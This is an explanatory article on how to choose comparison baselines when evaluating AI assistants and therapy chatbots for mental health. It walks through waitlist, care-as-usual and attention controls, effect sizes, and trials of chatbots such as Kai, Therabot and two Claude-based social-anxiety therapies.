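# Which comparison baseline should judge AI assistants in mental health conversations

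## What does it mean to compare an AI assistant with something?

People who feel anxious, low or suicidal now often write to AI assistants about it, and clinicians, regulators and the companies behind the assistants want to know whether this helps. To find out, they need a comparator, or baseline, that the AI has to match or beat. It may be a person, a service, another program, a fixed standard, or no support at all.

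In an ordinary case, a student who has slept badly for weeks tells an AI assistant at two in the morning that she has stopped seeing her friends and can't see the point of finishing her degree. Within seconds, the assistant asks whether she is thinking of killing herself, and she says no. It then guides her through a way to slow her thoughts and suggests that she see a doctor this week. She falls asleep around three.

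Whether the assistant did well depends on what we compare it with. A good therapist would have known about her bad winter two years ago, and would ask next Tuesday whether she had seen the doctor. The assistant fell short of that standard, but her therapist, if she has one, is asleep. So is her best friend, who might have said something clumsy but might also have come round with breakfast. A crisis line would have been open, staffed by people trained to judge how much danger a caller is in. In that comparison, what matters most is whether the assistant would have noticed if she had been in more danger. If she would otherwise have lain in the dark with her phone off, almost any kind and sensible reply looks like an improvement. Even that isn't certain, since she might have fallen asleep by half past two anyway.

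She could have been writing to a therapy chatbot or a general-purpose assistant. Developers build and offer therapy chatbots to relieve psychological symptoms. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do many jobs, and people bring their troubles to them although, as *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* points out, nobody designed them specifically for counselling. Good results for therapy chatbots don't automatically carry over to general-purpose assistants. Kai, a therapy chatbot, runs structured exercises from several schools of therapy, and when its software flags signs of acute distress, licensed clinicians review the flag and can step in. People using a general-purpose assistant can't assume that a clinician will review their conversations.

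### Why getting better proves little

Measuring people's symptoms before and after they use a chatbot for a few weeks is an obvious but weak test of whether it works. Scores tend to improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the chatbot.

Some people recover on their own. Exams end, a low mood lifts, or a breakup stops hurting so much. Scores can also improve through regression to the mean. Suppose a person's depression score varies between 6 and 14 from week to week, around an average of 10, and a study admits only people who score 12 or more. She can enter only during a bad week, so her next score will probably be closer to 10, whatever anyone does for her in between. Any study that recruits people because they feel bad right now will show some of this effect. Repeated measurement can also shift scores, because people often answer a questionnaire a little differently the second time.

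A randomised trial deals with all of these problems at once. Researchers recruit one pool of people and randomly assign each person to either get the chatbot or join a control group that doesn't. If the pool is large enough, people who are having a bad week, have exams coming up or are likely to recover anyway will be spread about evenly between the groups. Both groups then drift in about the same way for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so subtracting the control group's result from the chatbot group's removes that drift. The difference estimates what the chatbot added over the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without it.

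Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, ran a trial of this kind with 977 distressed university students in Israel. Chance sent 329 of them to Kai, 324 to face-to-face group therapy and 324 to a waitlist control, a group that gets no treatment during the study and is due to receive it afterwards. These are the average scores of the chatbot and waitlist groups before and after the 12 weeks, where a higher score means worse symptoms:

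| Scale and group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress, chatbot | 4.25 | 3.51 | −0.74 |
| Post-traumatic stress, waitlist | 4.57 | 4.04 | −0.53 |
| Depression, chatbot | 7.64 | 6.72 | −0.92 |
| Depression, waitlist | 7.91 | 8.90 | +0.99 |

On post-traumatic stress, the waitlist improved nearly as much as the Kai users without any help, and the trial found no evidence of a difference between the groups. Someone who saw only the first row would still conclude that Kai eases post-traumatic stress. On depression, the same reader would underestimate Kai, because the chatbot users improved by less than a point while the waitlist got worse by about the same amount. Perhaps the students were heading into a harder stretch of the year, or perhaps waiting itself made them feel worse.

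That last possibility is one reason to ask what a control group received. The group can get nothing, friendly attention, or a real treatment, and the choice affects the result. In this trial, Kai's advantage on depression was 1.91 points over the waitlist but only 0.65 over group therapy, and the smaller difference did not meet the stricter significance threshold that Shoshani's team had set.

News coverage often leaves out this detail. In 2025 MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* reported on Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, and opened by suggesting that AI can deliver therapy "with as much efficacy as" human clinicians, or more. The trial had roughly 200 participants. Half used Therabot, and they did better than the other half, who received no treatment, so the trial didn't compare Therabot with clinicians. Nick Jacobson, a psychologist on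 the team, said the effects resembled those in the best psychotherapy trials, but those trials had different participants and control groups. To show that a chatbot is no worse than a therapist, researchers have to test both in the same trial, usually a non-inferiority trial.

### Reading a result: effect size and confidence interval

The depression scale in the table is the PHQ-9, a form with nine questions about the past two weeks, on symptoms such as low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of being better off dead. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27, and 10 is the usual cut-off for depression that deserves clinical attention. Two other scales are common in chatbot trials. The GAD-7 measures anxiety with seven questions and a total of 0 to 21. The *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) from SAMHSA, the US agency for mental health and addiction services, classifies GAD-7 scores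 of 10 to 14 as moderate symptoms and 15 or more as severe. The SPIN measures social anxiety with 17 items and a total of 0 to 68.

A gap of two points means different things on each scale because the scales have different lengths, so researchers convert gaps into an effect size, written as d or g. The effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

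Shoshani and colleagues, for example, report that depression scores after 12 weeks averaged 8.90 in the waitlist group and 6.72 in the chatbot group, a gap of 2.18 points. The groups' standard deviations were 5.61 and 5.15, or about 5.4 when pooled.

d = 2.18 / 5.4 ≈ 0.40

The chatbot group started 0.27 points lower, though. Subtracting that leaves a difference of 1.91 points, or an effect size of about 0.35. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so this effect is between the two. If scores followed a bell curve, the average chatbot user would have ended up less depressed than about 64% of the waitlist group.

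A different sample of students would have given a somewhat different number, and the confidence interval shows how much the estimate might vary. For the 1.91-point gap, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.26 to 2.55 points, or about 0.23 to 0.47 as an effect size. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. It doesn't show whether two points on the PHQ-9 matter much to a person's life. It also applies only to people like those in the trial, who started with mild symptoms on average, and Shoshani's team had excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders.

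Papers also report effect sizes for a single group's change from before to after, which are easy to mistake for comparisons between groups. In this trial, the before-to-after effect size for depression among chatbot users was 0.19, about half the effect size from the comparison with the waitlist. In a trial where everybody improves, the before-to-after figure would be larger and make the chatbot look better.

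### Outcomes, replies and harm

So far the comparison has been about outcomes, meaning how people fare afterwards. Most people ultimately care about outcomes, but measuring them takes weeks and requires a control group.

A quicker kind of study compares the replies themselves. Researchers collect messages from distressed people, get an answer to each from an AI and from a human, and ask judges to rate the answers for empathy or soundness, ideally without knowing which is which. This can show that an assistant writes better replies than a counsellor, but not that the people who read them feel better months later. Users' own ratings have a similar weakness. In a national US survey of 12-to-21-year-olds, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called the advice somewhat or very helpful. That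 figure is high, but it has no comparator, and the respondents might have said the same of advice from a friend or a magazine column.

Evaluations should count harm separately from average symptom change. A chatbot could lower the average PHQ-9 score of a thousand users and still encourage one of them to hurt themselves, which would barely change the average. The worst events are also rare, so a trial with a few hundred people in each group can easily include none, even if the chatbot is dangerous.

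Many people also don't want a comparison at all when judging harm. "Fewer dangerous replies than an untrained friend would give" is a relative standard. "Never encourages self-harm" is an absolute standard, which holds whatever the alternatives do. An assistant can do well by either standard and badly by the other. Suppose that friends miss a veiled mention of suicide four times in ten and an assistant misses it twice in ten. The assistant does better than the friends but would still fail any rule that required it to catch nearly all such mentions. Now suppose a program answers every message with only the number of a crisis line. It meets the absolute standard because it never encourages self-harm, but it would be of little use to the student at two in the morning.

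### How many people do this, and what else they have

Estimates of AI use for mental health vary a lot, mostly because surveys differ in their questions and respondents. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research group, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health, and 9% had used it to talk through personal concerns as if with a companion. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which breaks down the same survey by age, reports that this share falls from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over.

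Higher figures usually come from surveys that ask a broader question or sample a narrower group. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for "emotional purposes" in the past year, a category that included companionship and social interaction as well as support. Only 4% did so daily. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study that found a rate of nearly a third among adults who already use generative AI, and almost half among users in severe psychological distress. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites surveys of adults with figures from 24% to 47%. For American adults as a whole, 10% to 16% seems the safest estimate.

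People usually compare AI assistants with professional care first, but many people with a mental illness don't receive that care. SAMHSA (2026) estimates that 54.6 million US adults had a mental illness in 2025 and that 50.9% of them received treatment, which leaves nearly 27 million who did not. Treatment is defined broadly enough that a prescription alone counts. Among people who felt they needed treatment but didn't get it, 72.9% thought they should have been able to cope on their own and 61.4% thought treatment would cost too much.

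Far fewer people count as treated under a stricter definition. In *Service coverage for major depressive disorder*, Santomauro, Vos and colleagues (2024) counted treatment as minimally adequate if a person had either a month of medication plus four visits to a doctor, or eight visits for psychotherapy. They estimated that 9.1% of people with major depression worldwide got this level of treatment in 2021, including 27.0% in high-income countries and 2.0% in sub-Saharan Africa. Even in rich countries, far fewer people may get adequate treatment than get any treatment. In *Mental health service coverage and gaps among adults in Europe*, Barbui, Alonso and colleagues (2025) report that 35.7% of Belgians with an anxiety disorder received some treatment and 11.2% received adequate treatment.

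For some users, the fair comparator is surely no help at all. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had turned to AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, which is what one would expect if AI were filling a gap. But people without a therapist may still have friends or family to talk to. In September 2025, the polling firm Verasight asked Americans who had used AI for emotional support whom they would talk to if the chatbots went away. *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports that 53% said they had a strong network of friends and family, 22% said they routinely saw a professional, and 17% said they would have no one. The sample was only 353 people, and answers about a hypothetical loss deserve some caution. Other surveys also suggest that some users have other support. Among the young people in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure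 for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, use was above average, at 27.7%, in the group who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health. Of the adults who told KFF they had used AI for mental health, 42% said they followed up with a mental health professional afterwards.

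## How much does the choice of control group change a psychotherapy trial's result?

Psychotherapy trials are the best evidence of how much the choice of control group matters. In depression trials, therapy can look about twice as effective when compared with a waitlist as when compared with reasonably good ordinary care.

People in therapy improve partly because some of them would have recovered anyway, partly because someone listens to them every week and gives them hope, and partly because the therapist teaches them something specific, such as how to check a gloomy belief against the facts. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* cites an estimate by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers and colleagues that nearly a third of the improvement in depression comes from spontaneous recovery and nearly half from things that any credible therapy supplies, such as attention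 and hope. That leaves roughly a sixth for the specific technique. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* gives a similar figure, 35%, for spontaneous change in depression.

Suppose that depression scores fall by 6 points during therapy, and that 2 of those points come from time, 3 from attention and hope, and 1 from technique. The therapy will then show an advantage of 4 points over no treatment but only 1 point over friendly attention. Real improvement may not split so neatly, but Mohr, Spring and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Selection and Design of Control Conditions for Randomized Controlled Trials* that the control group shapes a trial's result as much as the treatment does.

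### What each control group removes

| Control group | What participants receive | What they expect | What the comparison removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Questionnaires only | No help from the study | Natural recovery, regression to the mean, repeated measurement |
| Waitlist | Questionnaires now, treatment later | Help after a delay | The same, provided that waiting itself has no effect |
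| Care as usual | Whatever care they would ordinarily get | Ordinary care, which may be little | The same, plus the effect of that care |
| Attention control | Similar contact without the ingredient under test | Some benefit | Natural recovery, plus attention and hope |
| Pill placebo | An inactive pill and visits to a clinician | A pill that may be a real drug | Natural recovery, plus the clinician's attention and hope in the drug |
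| Another therapy | A real treatment | Benefit | Everything the two treatments share |

Researchers can't ethically assign seriously depressed people who ask for treatment to a group that never gets it, but they can use a waitlist because everyone on it is eventually treated. In the eating-disorder trials that *The effects of waiting time for outpatient psychotherapeutic interventions on patient-reported outcomes* describes, people on the waitlist usually completed assessments, waited for a fixed period and then completed them again. They received no regular attention and no treatment to believe in, so any advantage of therapy over the waitlist includes the benefits of attention and of expecting to improve.

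Comparing a new treatment with care as usual tests whether it would improve on what patients already get, which health services often want to know. But it is hard to know what usual care consists of, because some patients in these groups see experienced therapists or take antidepressants, and others get almost nothing. Mohr's team add that researchers usually train and supervise the therapists who deliver the new treatment, but not the usual-care clinicians. Part of the new treatment's advantage may therefore come from the supervision.

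An attention control is psychotherapy's nearest equivalent to a sugar pill, and a convincing one is hard to build. Therapists know when they are delivering the version that isn't supposed to work, and may put less effort into it. They are often told mainly what to avoid, such as discussing how to change one's thoughts, and little about what to do instead. A half-hearted control makes the treatment look more effective than it is. But a warm, attentive listener may relieve a lot of depression, so therapy that only narrowly beats a very good control may still be helping people a great deal.

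Researchers borrowed the pill placebo from drug trials, in which patients don't know whether their pill is real. People always know when they are having therapy, so a trial comparing therapy with a pill can't blind both groups equally. The pill also makes drugs and therapies hard to compare, because therapy trials mostly use other control groups. *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments?* covers 92 trials with depressed young people. Every drug trial used a placebo pill, while the 62 control groups in the therapy trials were 14 waitlists, 28 care-as-usual groups and 20 others. Comparing effect sizes from the two kinds of trial is therefore little help in judging which treatment works better.

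When a trial compares two therapies, the effects they share cancel out, so the remaining difference is usually small and takes a large trial to detect. A standard rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. Detecting an effect of 0.7, which is typical against a waitlist, takes about 33 people per group, while detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 400. Researchers with a small budget therefore have a good reason to choose a weak control group, even if they don't want to exaggerate a therapy's benefit.

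### How far the results move

Few trials include two different kinds of control group, so researchers usually have to compare control groups across trials with a network meta-analysis. If some trials compare therapy with a waitlist and others compare it with no treatment, researchers can use therapy as the common reference point to estimate how a waitlist compares with no treatment.

Furukawa, Noma and colleagues (2014), in *Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials*, applied this method to 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for depression, with 2,730 participants. CBT teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The outcome was response, meaning a marked improvement on a depression scale. The team reported odds ratios, which divide one group's odds of response by another's. The odds are the number of people who respond divided by the number who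 don't.

The Mental Elf's *It’s all in the control group*, a blog post on the paper, lists the odds ratios for CBT as 1.65 against attention controls, 2.36 against no treatment and 6.26 against waitlists. If half of the people who receive CBT respond, these ratios imply response rates of about 38% in an attention control group, 30% with no treatment and 14% on a waitlist. The interval for the comparison with attention controls ran from 0.76 to 3.13, so the data were compatible with CBT having no advantage over them.

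Surprisingly, the odds of response were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waitlist, even though neither group received anything during the trial. The waitlist group had been promised therapy, and the no-treatment group had not.

Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials*, using 123 trials with 12,596 participants. The waitlist was again the weakest control, but by a smaller margin. The odds of response were 1.93 times as high with no treatment as on a waitlist, 2.03 times as high with an attention control and 2.66 times as high with a placebo pill. The estimates for no treatment and attention are strikingly close, given that researchers often credit much of therapy's benefit to attention.

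An earlier review of 125 depression trials, which Mohr and other colleagues published in 2014, found a slightly different order. Therapy had its largest effects against waitlists and care as usual, moderate effects against no treatment and both kinds of placebo, and the smallest against other active treatments. Effects were also smaller when researchers gave the control group's therapists a manual, training and supervision, as one would expect if poorly delivered controls make a treatment look more effective.

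A larger set of trials helps to show where the gap comes from. Across 333 trials of therapy for adult depression, with 41,480 participants, the average effect size was 0.95 against waitlists and 0.63 against care as usual. The before-to-after changes within each group were:

| Type of trial | Improvement with therapy | Improvement in the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | 1.52 | 0.37 |
| Care as usual | 1.44 | 0.64 |

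(The before-to-after figures don't subtract exactly to 0.95 and 0.63 because they use a different standard deviation and fewer trials.) Treated patients improved by about the same amount in both kinds of trial, but improvement in the control groups differed much more. This suggests that therapy looks better against a waitlist mainly because people on waitlists improve less.

Symptoms fell by at least half in 16% of people on waitlists and 19% of people in usual care. Among treated patients, the rates were 42% in waitlist trials and 36% in usual-care trials. The researchers found only mixed evidence that the difference between the treated groups was real, but it may explain some of the larger effect in waitlist trials.

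Researchers see the same pattern in some other fields. *The effects of universal parental support programs* reports that parenting programmes reduced children's emotional problems by 0.28 compared with waitlists. They had no significant effect compared with more active controls, but few trials used those. For bulimia and binge eating, most of the evidence for CBT still comes from waitlist trials. The review *Cognitive behavioural therapy compared to control conditions* found no trials that compared CBT with a psychological placebo.

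### Care as usual is often close to no care

In the 2014 review, therapy's advantage over usual care was about as large as its advantage over a waitlist. This is strange, since people in usual care are supposed to be getting treatment. The most likely explanation is that many of them weren't getting much.

*Care-as-usual control groups across different settings in randomized trials on psychotherapy* (Cuijpers, Quero and colleagues, 2021) pooled 140 depression trials with 15,419 patients. The effect size for therapy ranged from 0.43 where usual care meant primary care to 0.73 where it meant no treatment. Results varied so much within each category that the differences between categories were not statistically significant. The effect differed more by location, averaging 0.52 in Western countries and between 0.84 and 1.28 elsewhere. Therapy may look better where usual care offers less, although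 the patients and trials probably differed in other ways.

Munder, Geisshüsler and colleagues (2022), in *Intensity of Treatment as Usual and Its Impact*, scored how much care the control groups in 89 depression trials received, using six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether everyone in the group got some treatment for depression, whether they could seek any care they liked, and whether mental health professionals treated them. The average care-as-usual group met one criterion. Only 9 of the 42 care-as-usual trials documented that everyone in the control group received active treatment for depression.

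The amount of care made a large difference to the results:

| Control group | Effect of therapy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Waitlist | 0.675 | 0.565 to 0.785 |
| Care as usual, no criteria met | 0.628 | 0.455 to 0.801 |
| Care as usual, at least one criterion met | 0.324 | 0.209 to 0.439 |

Psychotherapy's measured effect was about as large against thin usual care as against a waitlist, but half as large against richer usual care. Usual care counted as richer if it met at least one criterion. The researchers treated any criterion a paper didn't mention as unmet, so some of the thin groups may have received more care than their papers describe.

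An AI company's claim that its product beats care as usual therefore means little unless the company describes that care. A control group that gets little care can still be appropriate, because most people with major depression get less than minimally adequate treatment. But readers who assume this group had a doctor, a prescription and regular appointments will badly misjudge the result.

### Does waiting hold people back?

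Furukawa's team suggested that a waitlist might act as a nocebo, an inactive treatment that makes people feel worse because they expect it to. People promised CBT may have a motive to stay depressed until they receive it, while people promised nothing may look for help elsewhere. The motive to stay depressed seems less plausible to me than a milder effect, in which a person with an appointment in three months puts off calling the doctor or taking up running again.

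The word "nocebo" is probably too strong, because people on waitlists usually improve, though more slowly than others, and nobody tells them to expect to get worse.

The most direct test gives everyone the same help and randomises only what they are told about it. Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge did this with 185 problem drinkers in Toronto (*Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, 2013). Everyone received the same personalised feedback on their drinking. The researchers told one group that this feedback was the treatment, and told the other that it was information to read during a four-week wait for the treatment.

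Four weeks later, the groups did not differ clearly on any of the three planned measures of drinking. On a fourth measure, which the researchers added afterwards, 27.6% of the people who thought they had been treated were drinking within safe limits, compared with 13.6% of those who thought they were waiting. The waiting message seemed to matter most to people who had already started trying to cut down. Among them, average weekly drinks fell from 32.6 to 14.5 in the first group and from 35.5 to 21.4 in the waiting group. The message made almost no difference among people less ready to change. This pattern is consistent with waiting interrupting people's own efforts, but the trial was small and the pattern could be due to chance.

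A much larger trial gave weaker support. In *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* (2024), researchers randomised 3,388 people who had looked online for help with drinking, and gave them all immediate access to the same digital programme. Those told they were in the treatment group reported drinking about 5% less after a month than those told they had to wait. The interval ran from 17% less to 8% more, so there may have been no effect. Nearly three-quarters of participants also gave no data at one month. *Effects of a drinking motives and readiness to change tailored digital alcohol* describes a trial the same research group has since planned, in which the control group waits without knowing it. Nobody seems to have run an equally direct test in depression, where putting things off might matter more.

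Another possible explanation for the weak showing of waitlists is that different people enter different trials. *Is psychotherapy effective?* (Munder, Flückiger and colleagues, 2018) found that none of the six no-treatment trials in the 2014 network had enrolled people seeking treatment for depression. The participants were students or members of the public recruited through screening. Therapy tends to do little for people who didn't ask for it, and in the trial that supplied more than half of these participants, its effect was only 0.169. In a network meta-analysis, a small gap between therapy and no treatment makes it look as though untreated people do well. None of the 49 trials compared a waitlist with no treatment directly, so there was no data to correct that impression.

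Publication bias could also explain the differences between control groups. A small trial needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals prefer significant results, published small trials will show inflated effects. When Furukawa's team tried to adjust for this, the differences between control groups were no longer significant. In the 333-trial data, however, the gap between waitlist and usual-care trials remained both when researchers adjusted for publication bias and when they excluded the trials with a higher risk of bias.

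The two explanations are hard to separate because small trials may also use weaker control groups. Replication Index's *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?* (2026), a blog post, re-analyses the data from the 2022 study of usual care. Effects were about 0.23 larger against waitlists than against usual care. Less precise trials also had larger effects, a pattern researchers often read as publication bias, but this link halved once the analysis accounted for control group, country and type of therapy. However, the blogger had first dropped the few trials with negative results, so the analysis is a poor test of whether such results go unpublished.

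Evidence from schools fits the waiting account fairly well. *Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness*, a network meta-analysis of 90 studies, found that in trials of anxiety programmes for selected groups, pupils who got no intervention did better than pupils on a waitlist, by 0.37. In trials of whole-class programmes, where pupils have less reason to think of themselves as waiting for treatment, the type of control group made no clear difference.

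Effects against waitlists are sometimes similar to, or smaller than, effects against other controls. *Social-Media-Based Mental Health Interventions* reports smaller effects against waitlists than against active controls or usual care. Its explanation is that people who sign up through a social media advert can easily find other help online while they wait. *Two in one*, on an online programme for chronic pain and depressive symptoms, reports notable improvement among people on the waitlist and gives a similar explanation, among others. People on a waitlist today can use ChatGPT while they wait, which could make a therapy chatbot's advantage look smaller.

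It is well established that psychotherapy trials for depression find larger effects when the control group is a waitlist, but the reason is uncertain. Some of the gap probably arises because people on a waitlist put off trying to improve on their own, but the experiments with drinkers give little reason to think that this explains all of it.

### The case for waitlists

Some researchers think waitlists are the right control group for the most basic question about therapy, which is whether patients do better with it than without it. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck claimed that patients recovered no more often with psychotherapy than without it. In 2018 Cuijpers and colleagues revisited the claim with 369 comparisons from depression trials. The average effect size was 0.70, but it fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 after they excluded waitlist trials as biased and made other corrections. They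 concluded that Eysenck was probably wrong.

Munder and colleagues objected to the exclusion. They argued that Eysenck had compared therapy with no treatment, whereas people in usual care or on a placebo are getting something. Since researchers can't refuse treatment to people who seek it, they considered a waitlist the closest available estimate of how depression runs its course untreated. If people on a waitlist don't look for other help, that makes the estimate better, because being untreated means not getting help. They also noted that waitlisted patients improve by about 0.40 while they wait, perhaps because the prospect of treatment cheers them up. In that case, waitlist trials would underestimate the effect of therapy.

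This is a good answer to Eysenck, but it doesn't settle what to compare an AI assistant with. Without the assistant, its users would rarely just wait. Untreated people talk to a sister, see a doctor or change jobs. If people on a waitlist delay such steps because they have been promised therapy, they recover more slowly than they would have without that promise. A waitlist is a much better comparison for someone who is already queuing for treatment. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* notes that long waits are normal in Britain's National Health Service, where a waitlist can be a realistic control.

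### Beating a waitlist by less than usual care does

After removing extreme results and correcting for publication bias, Munder's team found that therapy beat waitlists by about 0.70, care as usual by 0.31 and other controls, such as pill and psychological placebos, by 0.43. These figures allow a rough comparison between the control groups themselves. Set waiting at zero:

- Psychotherapy: 0.70
- Care as usual: 0.70 − 0.31 = 0.39
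- Other controls: 0.70 − 0.43 = 0.27

Suppose a new treatment beats a waitlist by 0.30 in a large, well-run trial. Its developers can truthfully say that it works better than the control. But usual care beats a waitlist by 0.39, so the new treatment may be slightly worse than the care patients would ordinarily get (0.30 − 0.39 = −0.09), and barely better than a placebo. On the PHQ-9, using the standard deviation of about 5.4 from the Israeli student trial, the shortfall against usual care would be half a point. That difference matters little to someone who has no access to usual care, but other patients would have little reason to switch.

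The estimate of 0.39 is uncertain. The figure of 0.31 comes from a narrower set of trials of psychotherapy for adults with diagnosed depression, and the effect against waitlists in that set was 0.75. Using 0.75 makes usual care better than waiting by 0.44. The standard errors of the two effects, 0.09 and 0.11, imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.72 for that difference. If the true difference were 0.16, the new treatment would comfortably beat usual care.

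The subtraction also assumes that the waitlist and usual-care trials had similar patients, therapies and methods, which they often didn't. In the 333-trial data, waitlist trials more often recruited from the general public and tested guided self-help, while usual-care trials more often tested individual therapy. If people who answer an advert respond differently to therapy from people whose doctor refers them, part of the 0.39 reflects who took part rather than the effect of usual care.

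Usual care also varies too much to be summarised by a single number. Based on the 2022 figures, limited usual care is only 0.05 better than waiting, and more extensive usual care is 0.35 better. The same new treatment would beat limited usual care by 0.25 and fall short of more extensive usual care by 0.05. Researchers could avoid this guesswork by randomising people to the new treatment, usual care or a waitlist within one trial, but only three of the 333 trials had both kinds of control group.

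## What have chatbot trials shown against no help and against other software?

After a few weeks with a therapy chatbot, people are usually somewhat less depressed than people who got nothing. The evidence on anxiety is weaker. When the control group uses another program, such as ordinary ChatGPT or a chatbot from the 1960s, researchers haven't found a clear advantage for the therapy chatbot, though the trials so far could easily have missed one.

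Chatbot users in a trial get regular questionnaires about their mood, the hope that something new will help, a program that answers when they type, and advice drawn from therapy. A waitlist accounts only for the questionnaires and the passage of time. If the control group gets a self-help book, both groups have advice, and any difference comes mainly from the conversation. If the control group talks to a general-purpose assistant, both groups also have a conversation, and any remaining difference comes from the therapeutic design.

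### Therabot against a waitlist

The best-known result comes from a trial of Therabot. According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, the Dartmouth team used a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. Therabot prompted its users daily for four weeks. For the next four weeks, they could still write to it but received no prompts.

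National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a blog post on the trial, gives the average changes in depression on the PHQ-9:

| | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | 3.71 |

The waitlist group improved 43% as much as the Therabot group after four weeks, and 53% as much after eight. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users. If the waitlist group started at the same level, its symptoms fell by about 22% if the 51% refers to week four, or about 27% if it refers to week eight.

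The benefit is still sizeable. Dividing the 3.50 points by the standard deviation of the changes gives an effect size of roughly 0.58 for depression. The team itself reported four-week effect sizes of 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight, with wide confidence intervals (0.38 to 1.30 and 0.26 to 1.37). By week eight these had fallen to 0.79 and 0.63.

What produced the benefit is less clear. Users sent Therabot 260 messages on average, while the waitlist group had no comparable activity. The team tried to give both groups the same amount of contact with the researchers, so that contact probably doesn't explain the gap. But everyone knew which group they were in, and people who answer an advert for an AI therapy trial may expect a lot from AI. Staff also read Therabot's replies after it sent them, and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate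 reply. The trial therefore tested Therabot with supervision, as the Israeli trial tested Kai with clinicians on hand.

No clinicians delivered therapy in the Therabot trial, so it can't support the claim of equal efficacy in the MPR News report quoted earlier. Users did complete a questionnaire on how well they felt they worked with Therabot, and their scores resembled those of psychotherapy outpatients in other research. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) accordingly reports that people could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a professional. But someone can trust two helpers equally and still benefit much more from one of them.

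Academic papers make the same unsupported comparison. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, cites an earlier analysis of 18 chatbot trials that found an effect of 0.26 on depression and concluded that this was similar to the effect of face-to-face therapy. The listed control groups were mostly waitlists, books, usual care and no treatment, and none was face-to-face therapy.

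### When the waitlist improves too

In Sweden, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026), in *Anna vs. Judith*, tested two AI therapies on 102 adults with social anxiety. One delivered CBT. The other delivered psychodynamic therapy, which helps people notice feelings they avoid and patterns they repeat in relationships. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a second AI component checked every reply against the treatment protocol before the user saw it. Each therapy group and the waitlist had 34 people. After four weeks, social anxiety had changed as follows on the 68-point SPIN:

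| Group | Fall in score | Before-to-after effect size | Gap from waitlist at week 4 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychodynamic AI | 9.64 | 0.79 | 5.28 (−2.18 to 12.74) |
| CBT AI | 8.76 | 0.72 | 2.16 (−5.21 to 9.54) |
| Waitlist | 6.63 | 0.54 | |

Without the waitlist, both programs would have looked like clear successes. With it, neither did well enough to rule out chance.

Even 5.28 points is too high an estimate of the psychodynamic program's effect, because it is the gap between the two groups' final anxiety scores, and the program's users already scored 2.26 points below the waitlist before they started. Their anxiety fell by about 3 points more than the waitlist's. Using that difference reduces the effect size from the reported 0.43 to about 0.25.

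A month later, the gaps had widened to 7.87 points for the psychodynamic program and 6.22 for CBT, but only the psychodynamic gap was statistically significant. Hlynsson's team sees signs of a delayed benefit, which is possible, but the evidence is thin. After subtracting the psychodynamic group's head start, its advantage is about 5.6 points, slightly smaller than the nonsignificant CBT advantage. The article's methods section also limits comparisons with the waitlist to week four, the team had published no analysis plan beforehand, and only 43 of the 68 people in the AI groups gave scores at the follow-up.

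Hlynsson and colleagues suspect that people improved while they waited because of the questionnaires. Everyone rated their social anxiety weekly, which may have made them notice what they were avoiding and occasionally stop avoiding it. Repeated answering can also change how people understand the questions, so that scores fall without much change in their lives. Results on the other scales fit this explanation fairly well. The waitlist group's average depression score, which the team didn't track weekly, rose from 7.50 to 9.10. But regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern, because the team had selected people for high social anxiety and not for depression.

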